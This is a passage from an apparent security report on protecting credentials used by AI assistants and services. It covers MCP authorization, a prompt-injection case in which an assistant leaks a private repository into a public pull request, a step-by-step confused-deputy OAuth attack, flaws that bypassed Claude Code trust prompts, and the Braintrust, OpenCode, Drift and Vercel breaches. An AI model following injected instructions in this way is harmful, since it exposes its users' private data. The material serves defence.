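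Measures that limit the damage from a successful injection are therefore worth more than they might seem. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) puts scoped credentials and human approval in this category. Its review of 98 sources found 660 cases in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack. Only 278 of these (42%) had been tested directly. The case for a single-project token depends less on such tests than the case for a detector does, because GitHub refuses requests by applying a fixed rule, not by judging text.

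### What the MCP specification requires

MCP had no rules on authorization when Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. Dhamsania counts four revisions that have tightened authorization since then, and warns that servers built in MCP's first year probably rest on outdated assumptions. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, when Anthropic began adding support for it across the Claude products (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). The target date for the next version is 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

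Suppose a developer connects an assistant to GitHub's MCP server and to a calendar server run by a company they know little about. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the assistant to state the exact address of the server it wants to use, both when it asks for permission and when it collects the token. GitHub's server can then identify and reject the calendar token if the calendar company tries to use it there.

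This works only if the authorization server, which issues the tokens, supports such restrictions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires assistants to name the server regardless, so that the protection takes effect as soon as the authorization server adds support. The rule does not stop a thief who copies the GitHub token itself and uses it on GitHub's server.

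Many MCP servers fetch data from another service rather than holding it themselves. Such a server is not allowed to pass on the assistant's token, so it has to obtain a separate one from that service in its own name. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this ban. If the same token worked in both places, a thief could use it directly with the service and bypass any limits or monitoring on the MCP server. The service's logs might also show the wrong party behind a request, making an incident harder to investigate.

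The specification also recommends that an assistant ask for scopes step by step. It starts with the few that it needs for basic work, such as reading. When it attempts something that its token does not cover, the server refuses and names the missing scope:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write"
```

The assistant then asks the user to approve a new token with the additional scope, and tries again. A thief who copies the token before this approval gets only read permission.

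This scheme can still give an assistant more access than it needs. If a server does not specify which scopes a task needs, the assistant requests every scope the server lists, and a carelessly configured server may list them all. Each new token should also include the scopes the user approved before, so an assistant in daily use may gradually collect most of the available permissions. A developer can reverse this by revoking the grant from time to time and starting again.

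The other gap is that a scope such as `files:write` usually names a kind of action and may cover every file in the account. Requesting scopes step by step would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack if one read scope covered both public and private projects. The rules about where a token may be used would not have stopped it either, because the token was meant for GitHub's server and nobody passed it on. An assistant can follow all of these rules and still leak the data unless its token is also limited to particular projects.

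### A server turned against its own user

A confused deputy is a program that uses authority granted by one person to act for another who has no right to it. The assistant in the GitHub demonstration was one because it used the owner's access on a stranger's behalf. An MCP server can also become one without an attacker manipulating a language model.

Suppose that Maria uses an MCP server that connects assistants to her online file storage. *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker could exploit a badly designed server of this type:

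1. The MCP server has a single identity at the storage company, which it uses for all of its customers.
2. Maria connects her assistant. The storage company asks whether the MCP server may use her files, and she agrees. The company leaves a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
3. The attacker registers a program with the MCP server, which accepts registrations from anyone, and gives an address of the attacker's own for the replies.
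4. The attacker sends Maria a link that starts a login for this program, and she clicks on it.
5. The storage company recognises the cookie and the MCP server's identity, so it skips the question.
6. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now reach Maria's files through the server.

Maria approved the MCP server but not the attacker's program. The storage company could not tell that the program was behind the request, because every request from the MCP server carries the same identity. Two-factor login does not help if Maria is already logged in. The rule that a token must name its server does not help either, because the attacker's token is a genuine one for this server.

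The specification therefore requires separate consent for each client, meaning each program that connects to the MCP server. Before the server contacts the storage company, it must show Maria its own page naming the program, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the token. It must store her answer and apply it only to that program. In the example, Maria would see a request from a program she had never heard of, at a moment when she wasn't trying to connect anything, but this protects her only if she reads the page.

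The July 2026 version also discourages open registration, the feature that let the attacker sign up in the third step. The preferred method identifies each program by a web address that its maker controls, which makes a convincing identity harder for an attacker to invent. This is less effective for programs that run on the user's own computer, because another program there can claim the identity of a well-known assistant and wait for the reply. The specification recommends an extra warning in such cases.

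### How many servers follow the rules

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for MCP servers on the public internet. They collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then sent each one the protocol's opening message. 7,973 replied as a working MCP server would. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

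| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Among the servers that checked callers, almost half relied on a static credential, which works until somebody revokes it. The 40% without a check are less alarming because most of those sampled were tests or demonstrations. One exception gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

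*Exposed by Design* (2026) found even less use of OAuth in a smaller sample. Of the 414 servers it tested, 380 (91.8%) did not offer OAuth, and most of the 414 either were open or used static tokens, some of which were empty or easy to guess. The two studies chose their servers differently, so the difference between their results does not mean that OAuth use declined between May and August.

Servers that use OAuth may still use it badly. Zhou's team tested 119 of them in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws related to open registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The team tested only servers that allow open registration, so this figure does not describe OAuth servers in general. But 81 of the 119 stood between the assistant and another service, as Maria's server did, which suggests that the conditions for the confused deputy attack are common.

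Before connecting to a remote MCP server, a company can check whether the server offers OAuth, which scopes it requests at the first login, and whether it shows its own consent page for each new client.

### What approval prompts can and cannot do

Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, so the owner in the GitHub demonstration had several chances to stop the attack. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action carefully. Invariant Labs doubts they will, because many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking what the assistant does.

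Some figures support this doubt. *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) cites Anthropic's count that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule letting certain commands run without asking. Such a rule can be sensible, for example if it covers only the command that runs a project's tests, so the figure does not mean that half of all users approve everything. However, full auto-approval is common in some groups, as Liu's team saw in the sessions that passed through its decoy relays.

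People stop reading approval prompts because nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and injected text causes one request in 10,000. The developer would see a harmful request about once in 200 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Few people would still be reading closely by then. Asking more often makes this worse, because each extra harmless prompt strengthens the habit of approving without reading.

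A prompt also has to come before the action and describe it correctly. Check Point found two other flaws in Claude Code where this didn't happen. One involved hooks, which can run at the start of a session as well as before tool calls. The trust question mentioned running files "with your permission", which suggested that another prompt would follow. When the researchers answered yes, a hook from the project's settings ran immediately. Anthropic added a clearer warning in August 2025.

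The other flaw involved MCP servers that Claude Code was configured to start for a project. Claude Code normally prompted the developer to approve these servers, but an attacker could mark them as approved in the project's settings file. The command then ran before the developer had time to read the trust question. Since September 2025, Claude Code has waited for the developer's answer. The MCP specification now requires any application that sets up local servers with one click to show the full command and get explicit approval first.

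Software can make some of the permission decisions for the developer. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a post by John Hughes, dated 25 March 2026, whose title describes Claude Code's "auto mode" as a safer way to skip permissions. This may well be better than a developer who approves everything. But Kao's team found that none of the 18 detectors they tried could reliably recognise harmful instructions in documents, which is a reason not to rely on automatic checks alone.

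It is better for the assistant to ask for approval less often, and about actions that a person can judge. In the GitHub demonstration, a prompt to list issues or read a file would have looked routine. The prompt to create the pull request was different because the text to be published included the owner's salary. If the token covers only one project, the assistant can read everything in that project without asking, and the developer can focus on reviewing whatever is about to become public. A request for access to a second project would also stand out during a task that concerns only the first.

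## Services that store their customers' provider keys: Braintrust and OpenCode in 2026

A developer can avoid every mistake described so far and still have a provider key stolen, because another company may hold a copy. In May 2026 attackers entered an AWS account at Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor their AI products. In October an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode, which makes the coding assistant of the same name. Both companies stored provider keys for their customers and had to ask them to replace those keys.

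### Why these services ask for keys

Suppose a company's support assistant runs on Claude. Before changing the assistant's instructions, the company wants to test the new version on 500 old questions and have another model grade the answers. An evaluation service can run these 1,000 model calls overnight. Customers usually give the service a provider key, and the provider bills them directly for the calls.

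Monitoring services that use a model to grade live conversations need a key for the same reason. A coding service can use one to share access within a team. In OpenCode Console, an optional online service, a team saves its key once and members use the models without seeing it, as they would with the company's own gateway. Customers may also prefer their own provider account because of the terms. Braintrust notes that the customer's agreement with the provider, including any promise not to retain prompts and replies, then applies to them.

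The service therefore collects keys from many companies. In SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Jaime Blasco, technology chief of the security company Nudge Security, described such tools as credential warehouses. He thought Braintrust had probably stored keys belonging to Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion, Ramp and Stripe, among others. These are not confirmed victims, but his estimate shows how many large companies one intrusion could affect.

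Some customers can avoid handing over a key. A service that only records model calls doesn't need one, because the customer's own software makes the calls and sends the service a copy. Braintrust also offers some models, mostly open-weight ones, through its own accounts. These models would not help the company in the example, which needs to test its assistant on Claude.

### Braintrust, May 2026

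Braintrust discovered the intrusion on 4 May, after someone reported suspicious behaviour, and emailed customers the next day. According to SecurityWeek, the company believed the attackers had probably gained access to customers' provider keys through the AWS account. Braintrust locked the account, restricted access to related systems and replaced its own internal credentials.

Braintrust's notice, quoted in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026), confirmed that the incident had affected one customer. Three more had reported suspicious rises in their model usage, which Braintrust was still investigating. The company had found no wider exposure, but it warned the administrators of every organisation with a stored provider key and advised all customers to replace their organisation-level keys. This caution was justified because the Stony Brook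 experiment suggested that thieves sometimes hold a key for weeks before using it.

Braintrust stores project-level keys, which each serve one project, in the part of its system that a customer can run in its own cloud account. It stores organisation-level keys, which serve all of a customer's projects, in the part that Braintrust always runs itself. If this was already the arrangement in May, Braintrust would still have held the organisation-level keys of a customer that hosted its own data for safety.

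Braintrust told customers to delete or revoke the old keys on its settings page, enter new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change. A new timestamp shows only that Braintrust has a new key. The model provider accepts the old key until someone revokes it with the provider, so a customer who used only Braintrust's settings page would have left the thief with a working key.

### OpenCode Console, October 2026

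The intruder reached OpenCode's system on the night of 16 October, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). OpenCode emailed the affected users the next morning and told them to revoke their keys with each provider. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, quotes the email, which described a "legacy system" that the company was already shutting down. Such a system can be dangerous because staff have turned their attention to its replacement while the secrets on it still work. OpenCode could have deleted the stored keys before starting the rest of the shutdown.

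The breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside provider. OpenCode has not published how many Console users it has, so the number of people who lost keys can't be calculated from that percentage. People who used only OpenCode's command-line or desktop program were unaffected because those programs store keys on the user's machine.

OpenCode has said only that the keys "may have been exposed". Several users reported charges for usage that was not theirs. The Hacker News cites one who lost $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, and another who put his losses at $1,700. So many reports in the same few days make it very likely that someone copied the keys and used them, although any one of these charges could have another cause.

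OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack" without explaining the connection. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which a competitor may collect by sending a huge number of requests. Anthropic said in September that laboratories doing this had used stolen API keys, among other means, according to The Hacker News. Keys from many genuine customers would suit this purpose because they would spread the requests over accounts that the provider had no reason to distrust.

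OpenCode said it was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the response. Anthropic cancelled all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked, according to its employee Lydia Hallie (新智元, *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷*, 2026). *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent some users usage alerts before OpenCode's email arrived. Google, citing excessive use, suspended the project of a user who had been charged about €200. The suspension stopped the thief along with anything else the user was running in that project.

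Neither Braintrust nor OpenCode seems to have published a full account of the cause since.

### Notice, revocation and usage logs

Both companies warned their customers quickly. Braintrust did so a day after discovering the intrusion, and OpenCode sent its email the morning after the known access. Neither has published when the intruder first got in, so the true delay may be longer, and customers should also check their usage from before the announced dates. Even one night can be expensive, since METR's thief spent about $1,200 an hour on average, which would come to more than $14,000 in twelve hours.

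Neither company could revoke the keys, because only the provider that issued a key can cancel it. The owner can revoke the key through the provider's website, but has to read the warning first, and an email sent on a Saturday morning, as OpenCode's was, may go unread until Monday. The provider can cancel all the suspected keys at once, as Anthropic did. This also interrupts the legitimate programs that use them, though for most owners a short interruption is better than being charged for whatever a thief uses.

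A customer investigating the theft can find every call made with the key in the provider's usage log. The service's log includes only the calls that went through the service, so it omits any that a thief makes directly to the provider with a copied key. For the same reason, a budget set in OpenCode Console could not limit the thief's spending on those calls.

Comparing the two logs can reveal a theft. If the provider billed $300 for a key on a day when Console recorded $12 of usage, someone else spent the other $288. This works only if the customer gave the key to Console alone. If the key also runs the company's website and three internal tools, the customer has to account for their usage first. Braintrust's customers may have faced the same difficulty as METR, since a large evaluation can look just like a theft.

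### A separate key for each service

A dedicated key makes a theft less harmful and easier to trace, but does not prevent it. Poireault relays advice from the security company Safeguard to give Console its own restricted key instead of one that the customer's products also use. The key must still be able to run models, so a thief can use it too. The owner can limit the loss by setting a spending cap with the provider and, where the provider allows it, restricting the key to the models that the service needs.

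Prepaying for usage does not always cap spending. 新智元 reports that the thefts emptied some users' balances and triggered automatic top-ups, so the spending continued. The owner of an account that a service uses should switch off automatic top-ups, or at least limit them.

The key should also belong to a separate project or account. FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) describes how Google suspended a developer's entire Google Cloud production account after a thief used up its quota. If the stolen key had belonged to a project used only for Console, Google could have suspended that project without affecting the developer's own customers.

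A dedicated key also makes it easier to respond quickly to a theft. Safeguard recommends creating a replacement before revoking the old key, which avoids an interruption but gives the thief more time to use the old one. An owner whose key runs a dozen programs may need hours to update them all. If only Console uses the key, the owner can revoke it immediately and lose only a few minutes' access to Console.

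### What encryption at rest protects

Stapleton-Gray (2026) wrote on Braintrust's website in January that the company's hosted service encrypted all data in transit and at rest. Four months later, Braintrust had to tell customers to replace their keys. Encryption at rest helps protect stored data if someone copies only the database, but it helps much less if an intruder can use the service's own systems. The same applies to credentials stored by a gateway.

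Braintrust stores only a hash of each API key it issues to customers. When a customer sends a key, Braintrust hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash, so it doesn't need to store the original. It cannot do this with a customer's Anthropic key, because Anthropic will accept only the key itself. Braintrust therefore encrypts provider keys so that it can decrypt them later, and an attacker with the same access as its software may be able to decrypt them too.

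How hard it is for an attacker to read stored provider keys depends partly on where the service keeps the decryption key. PromptGate, a small service that forwards model requests, uses one master key to decrypt every stored provider key, as well as OAuth tokens and credentials for MCP servers. An attacker who obtains the database and the master key can read all of these credentials. Strake, a similar service, encrypts each provider key with a different random key, then encrypts that random key with a master key kept in a separate store. An attacker who copies Strake's database still has to get into that store to read the provider keys.

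Strake decrypts a provider key only in memory, for the tens of milliseconds it takes to forward a request. This keeps the key out of logs and backups, but an attacker who controls the forwarding program can copy each key when its owner next sends a request. The attacker would have the busiest customers' keys within minutes.

### Encryption under the customer's own key

Some services let the customer control the encryption key. The customer keeps it in a key management service, a cloud system that decrypts data on request without releasing the key, and lets the vendor make those requests. Pinecone, a search database company, offers this to customers who run its software in their own cloud account. It protects documents and search indexes, but a service could protect stored provider keys the same way.

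This would help most against an intruder who copies a database or an old backup. If OpenCode's retired system had held encrypted keys but no longer had permission to decrypt them, the intruder would have got no usable keys. The customer could also see each decryption in the key management service's log and withdraw permission at any time.

Even with customer-controlled encryption, an intruder who controls the running service can request decryption just as the service does. Once the intruder has the provider key in plain text, withdrawing permission to decrypt does not help, and the customer has to revoke the provider key. Customer-controlled encryption is therefore a useful addition for large customers, but it does not justify giving a service a key without a spending cap.

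### Access that the customer can withdraw

A service does not have to store a permanent key if the customer can delegate access. Braintrust supports this for Bedrock, Amazon's model service. The customer creates a role (a named set of permissions) in its own AWS account and allows Braintrust to use it. When Braintrust needs to run a model, it asks Amazon for temporary credentials for that role. Braintrust also offers workload identity federation for OpenAI, Anthropic and two cloud services, but only for organisation-level connections on its hosted service.

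An intruder who copied Braintrust's stored settings would find the role's name but no usable credential. An intruder who could act as Braintrust's own software could still request temporary credentials, so this defence would not necessarily have prevented misuse in May. It would have made recovery much easier, because the temporary credentials would have expired soon after Braintrust locked the intruder out, and customers would have had no permanent key to replace. Customers could also have cut off access themselves by withdrawing the role's permission and blocking any credentials that Amazon had already issued.

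### An inventory of keys held by vendors

A customer can act on a vendor's warning only if it knows which keys the vendor has. Safeguard advised OpenCode users to list every key that anyone had ever stored in their Console workspace, including those added by other administrators. Making this list after a breach is slow, particularly if someone who added a key has left the company, but a company can prepare it in advance. The entries below are invented.

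| Service | Provider and project | Key ends in | Monthly cap | Who can revoke it | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation service | Anthropic, "evals" | 4QX | $2,000 | Research lead | Nightly tests |
| Coding service | OpenAI, "coding" | 9TB | $500 | IT desk | The team's shared coding access |
| Old monitoring trial | Google, "production" | 7LM | None | Unknown | Unknown |

The last line is the most urgent. The company no longer uses the service, but the service may still have the key, which belongs to the production project and has no cap. Revoking the key before anything happens causes little disruption, once somebody has checked the provider's usage log for other programs that depend on it.

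The list will be incomplete if employees give keys to services without telling anyone. The provider's website shows which keys exist, but not who has copies of them. A company can keep better track by naming each key after the one service that may hold it and checking any key without such a name. Braintrust's settings page now shows who last changed each key and when, and warns about keys that have not changed for six months. Replacing keys every six months would disable copies left in systems that a vendor has forgotten, but it would not stop an intruder who is already reading the stored keys.

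After replacing a key, the owner should try the old one. If the provider returns an authentication error, the thief's copy no longer works either.

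## Stolen OAuth tokens: Drift in 2025 and Context.ai in 2026

Braintrust and OpenCode stored keys for paid model calls. Many other AI services store OAuth tokens, which let them read or change a customer's mail, files or sales records. In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy records from a large number of companies. In early 2026 an attacker stole a token that an employee of the web hosting company Vercel had granted to an AI office tool. The attacker used it to get into Vercel's internal systems and reach secrets belonging to Vercel's customers, who had no dealings with the office tool.

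### How attackers reached Drift's tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and pass likely buyers to their sales staff. Many connect it to Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records. To do this, an administrator logs in to Salesforce once and approves an OAuth grant, and Salesforce then issues tokens to Drift. Salesloft, which owns Drift, kept these tokens in its own AWS account.

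Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that Mandiant's investigation found the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code from several projects, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs that run on GitHub). They also used Salesloft's personal access tokens to look for secrets. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for Drift customers' integrations.

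According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), the attackers could move from GitHub to AWS because Salesloft stored its deployment secrets in GitHub. Its AWS account was therefore only as safe as its GitHub account. Most customers probably thought of Drift as one more approved application inside Salesforce and didn't realise that anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud could reach their records.

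The intrusion began on 22 March, but the attackers did not start copying customers' data until August. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers automated the thefts with a Python program. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, as saying that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

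Google counted over 700 potentially affected organisations, though not all of them lost data. Attackers targeted the identity company Okta, for example, but its Salesforce settings blocked the stolen token.

### Why the attackers wanted support cases

The attackers copied accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. Google concluded that they mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the copied text for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Even after somebody revoked the stolen Drift tokens, an AWS key found in a support case would keep working until its owner revoked it separately.

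Support cases contain credentials because people paste them in when they ask for help. A customer whose program cannot connect may send the support team a log with an API token in it. Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, does not ask customers for secrets, but it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen cases. These belonged to its customers, so the break-in at Salesloft had put those customers' accounts at risk. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious use of any.

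Cloudflare reconstructed the attack on its Salesforce data from logs:

| Time (UTC) | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Examined how support cases are structured and ran a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and checked the limits on automated requests |
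| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Exported the text of the cases from a new network address, then deleted the export job |

The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The attackers deleted the export job 24 seconds later, which hid the main evidence but did not erase the other logs. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export.

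The attackers appear to have used the secret scanner TruffleHog. On 9 August, a request labelled with the tool's name tested a Cloudflare token, which was invalid and may have come from another victim. Larsen's team recommends that companies run TruffleHog on their own Salesforce records. Doing this every week, and deleting and revoking any secrets found, would leave much less for a thief to steal. A support form could also reject text that looks like a key before anyone saves it.

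On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for organisations. Salesloft's first announcements had wrongly said that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. After Google's finding, Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. That is a sensible starting point whenever an intruder has had access to a vendor's stored tokens, because the first misuse discovered may not be the only one.

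### From an AI office tool to Vercel

Context.ai sells AI software to companies. In June 2025 it also released AI Office Suite, a product for individuals in which AI agents made documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The agents could act in the user's other applications if the user granted access. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access.

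The attack probably went as follows:

1. In February 2026, a program called Lumma Stealer, which collects saved passwords and login sessions, infected the machine of a Context.ai employee.
2. In March, the attacker entered Context.ai's AWS environment and took OAuth tokens belonging to users of the Office Suite.
3. With one of these tokens, the attacker took over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
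4. Through that account, the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account and from there into internal systems.
5. The attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those that the customers had not marked as sensitive.

The first step, the infection, is the least certain. The security company Hudson Rock found it, and TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that the company considered it a likely point of origin. The bulletins from Context.ai and Vercel (2026) describe only the later steps.

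Context.ai noticed the intrusion into its AWS environment in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer it believed was affected, and shut down the environment along with the Office Suite. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens too. Shutting down the servers did not disable those tokens, because Google had issued them and would still accept them.

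Some early reports exaggerated the attack. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) at first dated the initial compromise to June 2024 and said the attacker had gone undetected for 22 months. On 21 April it corrected the date to February 2026 and the undetected period to about two months. It also withdrew its suggestion that secrets had been exposed across the whole platform. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts. During its review, Vercel also found a few compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to this incident or to its own systems. It closed the incident on 16 October.

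Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million. Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts who wrote about Drift, said on his website that the seller was probably an imposter.

One Vercel customer said publicly that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the incident, OpenAI had warned them about a leaked provider key that existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro points out that this is a single report and does not prove that Vercel already knew. Still, anyone who gets a leak notice for a key stored in only one place should suspect that place and replace the other secrets stored there.

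### Why passwords and second factors did not help

In both cases, the victim had logged in properly and approved the application before the theft. Agarwal notes in *What the Vercel Context AI incident means for you* that an application approved through Google stores its access and refresh tokens on its own servers. A thief who copies both can renew access as the application does, without logging in.

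Changing the password would not have ended the thief's access either, because OAuth tokens remain valid after a password change, according to Trend Micro. The user or an administrator has to revoke the grant itself. Many people who suspect a break-in change their password first and may then believe that the thief no longer has access.

The requests also looked as though they came from the approved application, because they used a valid Drift token and stayed within Drift's permissions. The two visible differences were that they came from unfamiliar network addresses and that some carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which the attackers' program had added. Administrators could search for that label once Google had published it, but the attackers could have changed it at any time. The network address was harder to disguise, so the defence that worked best against this attack relied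 on it.

At Vercel, the token only gave the attacker initial access. Trend Micro notes that how the attacker got from the Workspace account into Vercel's internal systems is not public. A work email account often gives access to other accounts, because many services let people log in with Google or reset a password by email. A second factor on those services might have stopped the attacker, unless the services relied on Google to check it.

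### What only the platform could do

On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. Google told CyberScoop that the attacks then stopped. A customer could revoke only its own grant, and first had to know that something was wrong. Cloudflare found out three days later, after the attackers' token had stopped working.

Salesforce also removed Drift from its application marketplace. According to its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce disabled the Drift connection on 27 August and all other Salesloft integrations a day later. Salesloft had no evidence that attackers had misused the other integrations, and customers who relied on them had to work with old data until Salesforce restored the connection in September. This disruption was reasonable while nobody knew how far the intruder had got.

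The application's owner can also cut off a thief. Salesloft replaced Drift's client keys, the credentials an application uses to identify itself when it requests tokens, and said this invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. But Salesloft could not cancel the ordinary API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services. Those customers had to revoke the keys with the services that issued them, as Braintrust's customers had to do with their provider keys.

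A platform can revoke only the tokens it issued. Salesforce's revocation on 20 August did not affect the Drift Email tokens, which Google had issued. Google revoked those and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace after its investigation confirmed the theft on 28 August. If Salesloft had warned every connected platform on 20 August, they could all have revoked their tokens while the investigation continued.

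Context.ai had a similar opportunity to cancel every user's token in March 2026. An intruder had been in the environment where it stored the tokens, and it was closing the product anyway, so cancelling them would have inconvenienced very few people. This might not have protected Vercel, since Trend Micro dates the first use of the stolen token to March as well, but it would have limited how long the attacker could use that token. Borecraft (2026) reports that Google has since deleted the account behind the application. Vercel published the application's identifier so that administrators at other organisations could check whether their employees had approved the application. It estimated that the wider compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

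Revoking a stolen token does not recover data the thief has already copied or cancel any credentials in that data. Revoking the Drift tokens stopped further theft from Cloudflare, but the 104 API tokens in the stolen cases still worked until Cloudflare replaced them.

### Approving applications and limiting their access

Requiring an administrator to approve new applications would probably have prevented the Vercel attack. Google Workspace lets administrators see which outside applications have access and control what those applications can reach. An administrator could easily have refused the employee's request, because it would have given access to everything in the account to a consumer product from a company with which Vercel had no contract.

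An approval step would not have stopped the Drift attack, because customers had chosen Drift deliberately and a careful reviewer would have had no obvious reason to reject it. Trend Micro recommends that companies treat each OAuth grant as a vendor relationship, reviewing it at the start and periodically afterwards. A reviewer could ask where the vendor stores its tokens and how quickly it could revoke them all. The answers would help the company decide how much access to give, though they would not reveal a break-in like the one at Salesloft.

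Approval also takes time. If employees wait two weeks for an answer about a harmless tool, some will use it with a personal account and copy company documents into it, where no administrator can revoke anything. One compromise is to skip review for applications that ask only for the user's name and email address, and to send requests for mail, files or calendars to an administrator.

Narrow scopes would have reduced the loss in both cases. A chat agent needs to record a visitor's details and perhaps look up which salesperson handles an account, but it probably doesn't need the full text of every support case. A Salesforce integration acts through a user account, whose permissions limit what it can read. Cloudflare advises companies not to use administrator accounts for vendors and to give each integration only the access it needs. If the Drift account had been unable to read cases, the attackers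 would still have got names and contact details, but not the 104 tokens.

An AI office tool is harder to restrict because its users want it to work with their documents. It could still request access only to files the user picks, and it doesn't need to read all of a person's mail to make a spreadsheet. The Vercel employee chose "Allow All", which gave the attacker much broader access. Administrators can block that option, and if a company instead relies on each employee to refuse it, one of them will eventually accept.

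### Removing grants that nobody uses

Companies often stop using a product without disconnecting it. BeyondMachines' *SpyCloud confirms data exposure in Salesloft Drift supply chain attack* reports that the security company SpyCloud was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but the attackers could still reach its Salesforce data. SpyCloud removed the remaining integrations only after the theft.

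Secureworks, another security company, shut down its Drift installation and every associated integration in April 2025, according to Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025). The attackers already had access to Salesloft's GitHub account by then, but they did not start using the stolen tokens on Salesforce until August. Sophos still used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, so there was no Salesforce token to steal. Visitors to its website could presumably still chat, but its staff had no automatic link to sales records.

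Trend Micro suggests revoking any application unused for 90 days. The "last used" date can be misleading, though, because a forgotten integration may keep copying data or renewing its tokens in the background, and a thief's requests would also make it look active. It is safer to ask the person who approved the application whether they still need it, and to revoke the grant if nobody knows.

This defence might have helped Vercel if the employee had stopped using the Office Suite by March. It would help anyone who tried an AI tool, decided against it and left its access in place. Cancelling the subscription or deleting the application from a laptop does not necessarily revoke the grant.

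### Accepting tokens only from known addresses

Okta used Drift and had connected it to Salesforce, so the attackers had a working token for its data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attackers' attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* contrasts Okta with Zscaler, another security company that used Drift, whose controls did not stop the attack.

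IP address restrictions suit integrations such as Drift, whose servers always connect from the same few addresses. Salesloft had published those addresses before the attack, and Salesforce lets customers restrict each connected application to a list of addresses, so any customer could have set up the same protection.

The list has to contain only the application's own addresses, not all of its cloud provider's. Drift's servers ran in AWS, but so did one of the machines the attackers used to explore Cloudflare's data. A customer who had allowed all AWS addresses would have let that machine in.

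Okta's rule worked again a few months later. Starting in late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, a service that helps companies keep their customers, and tried to use them on Salesforce in the same way. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that over 200 organisations had their tokens exposed. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again lost nothing. Gainsight, too, had published its IP addresses in advance.

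Okta says setting up address restrictions took significant effort. To restrict employees as well as applications, it had to route all staff through a company network with fixed addresses. Many cloud services do not offer address restrictions, so a company can protect only some of its data this way. The list of allowed addresses must also be kept up to date, because an integration will stop working if its vendor moves to new servers without warning.

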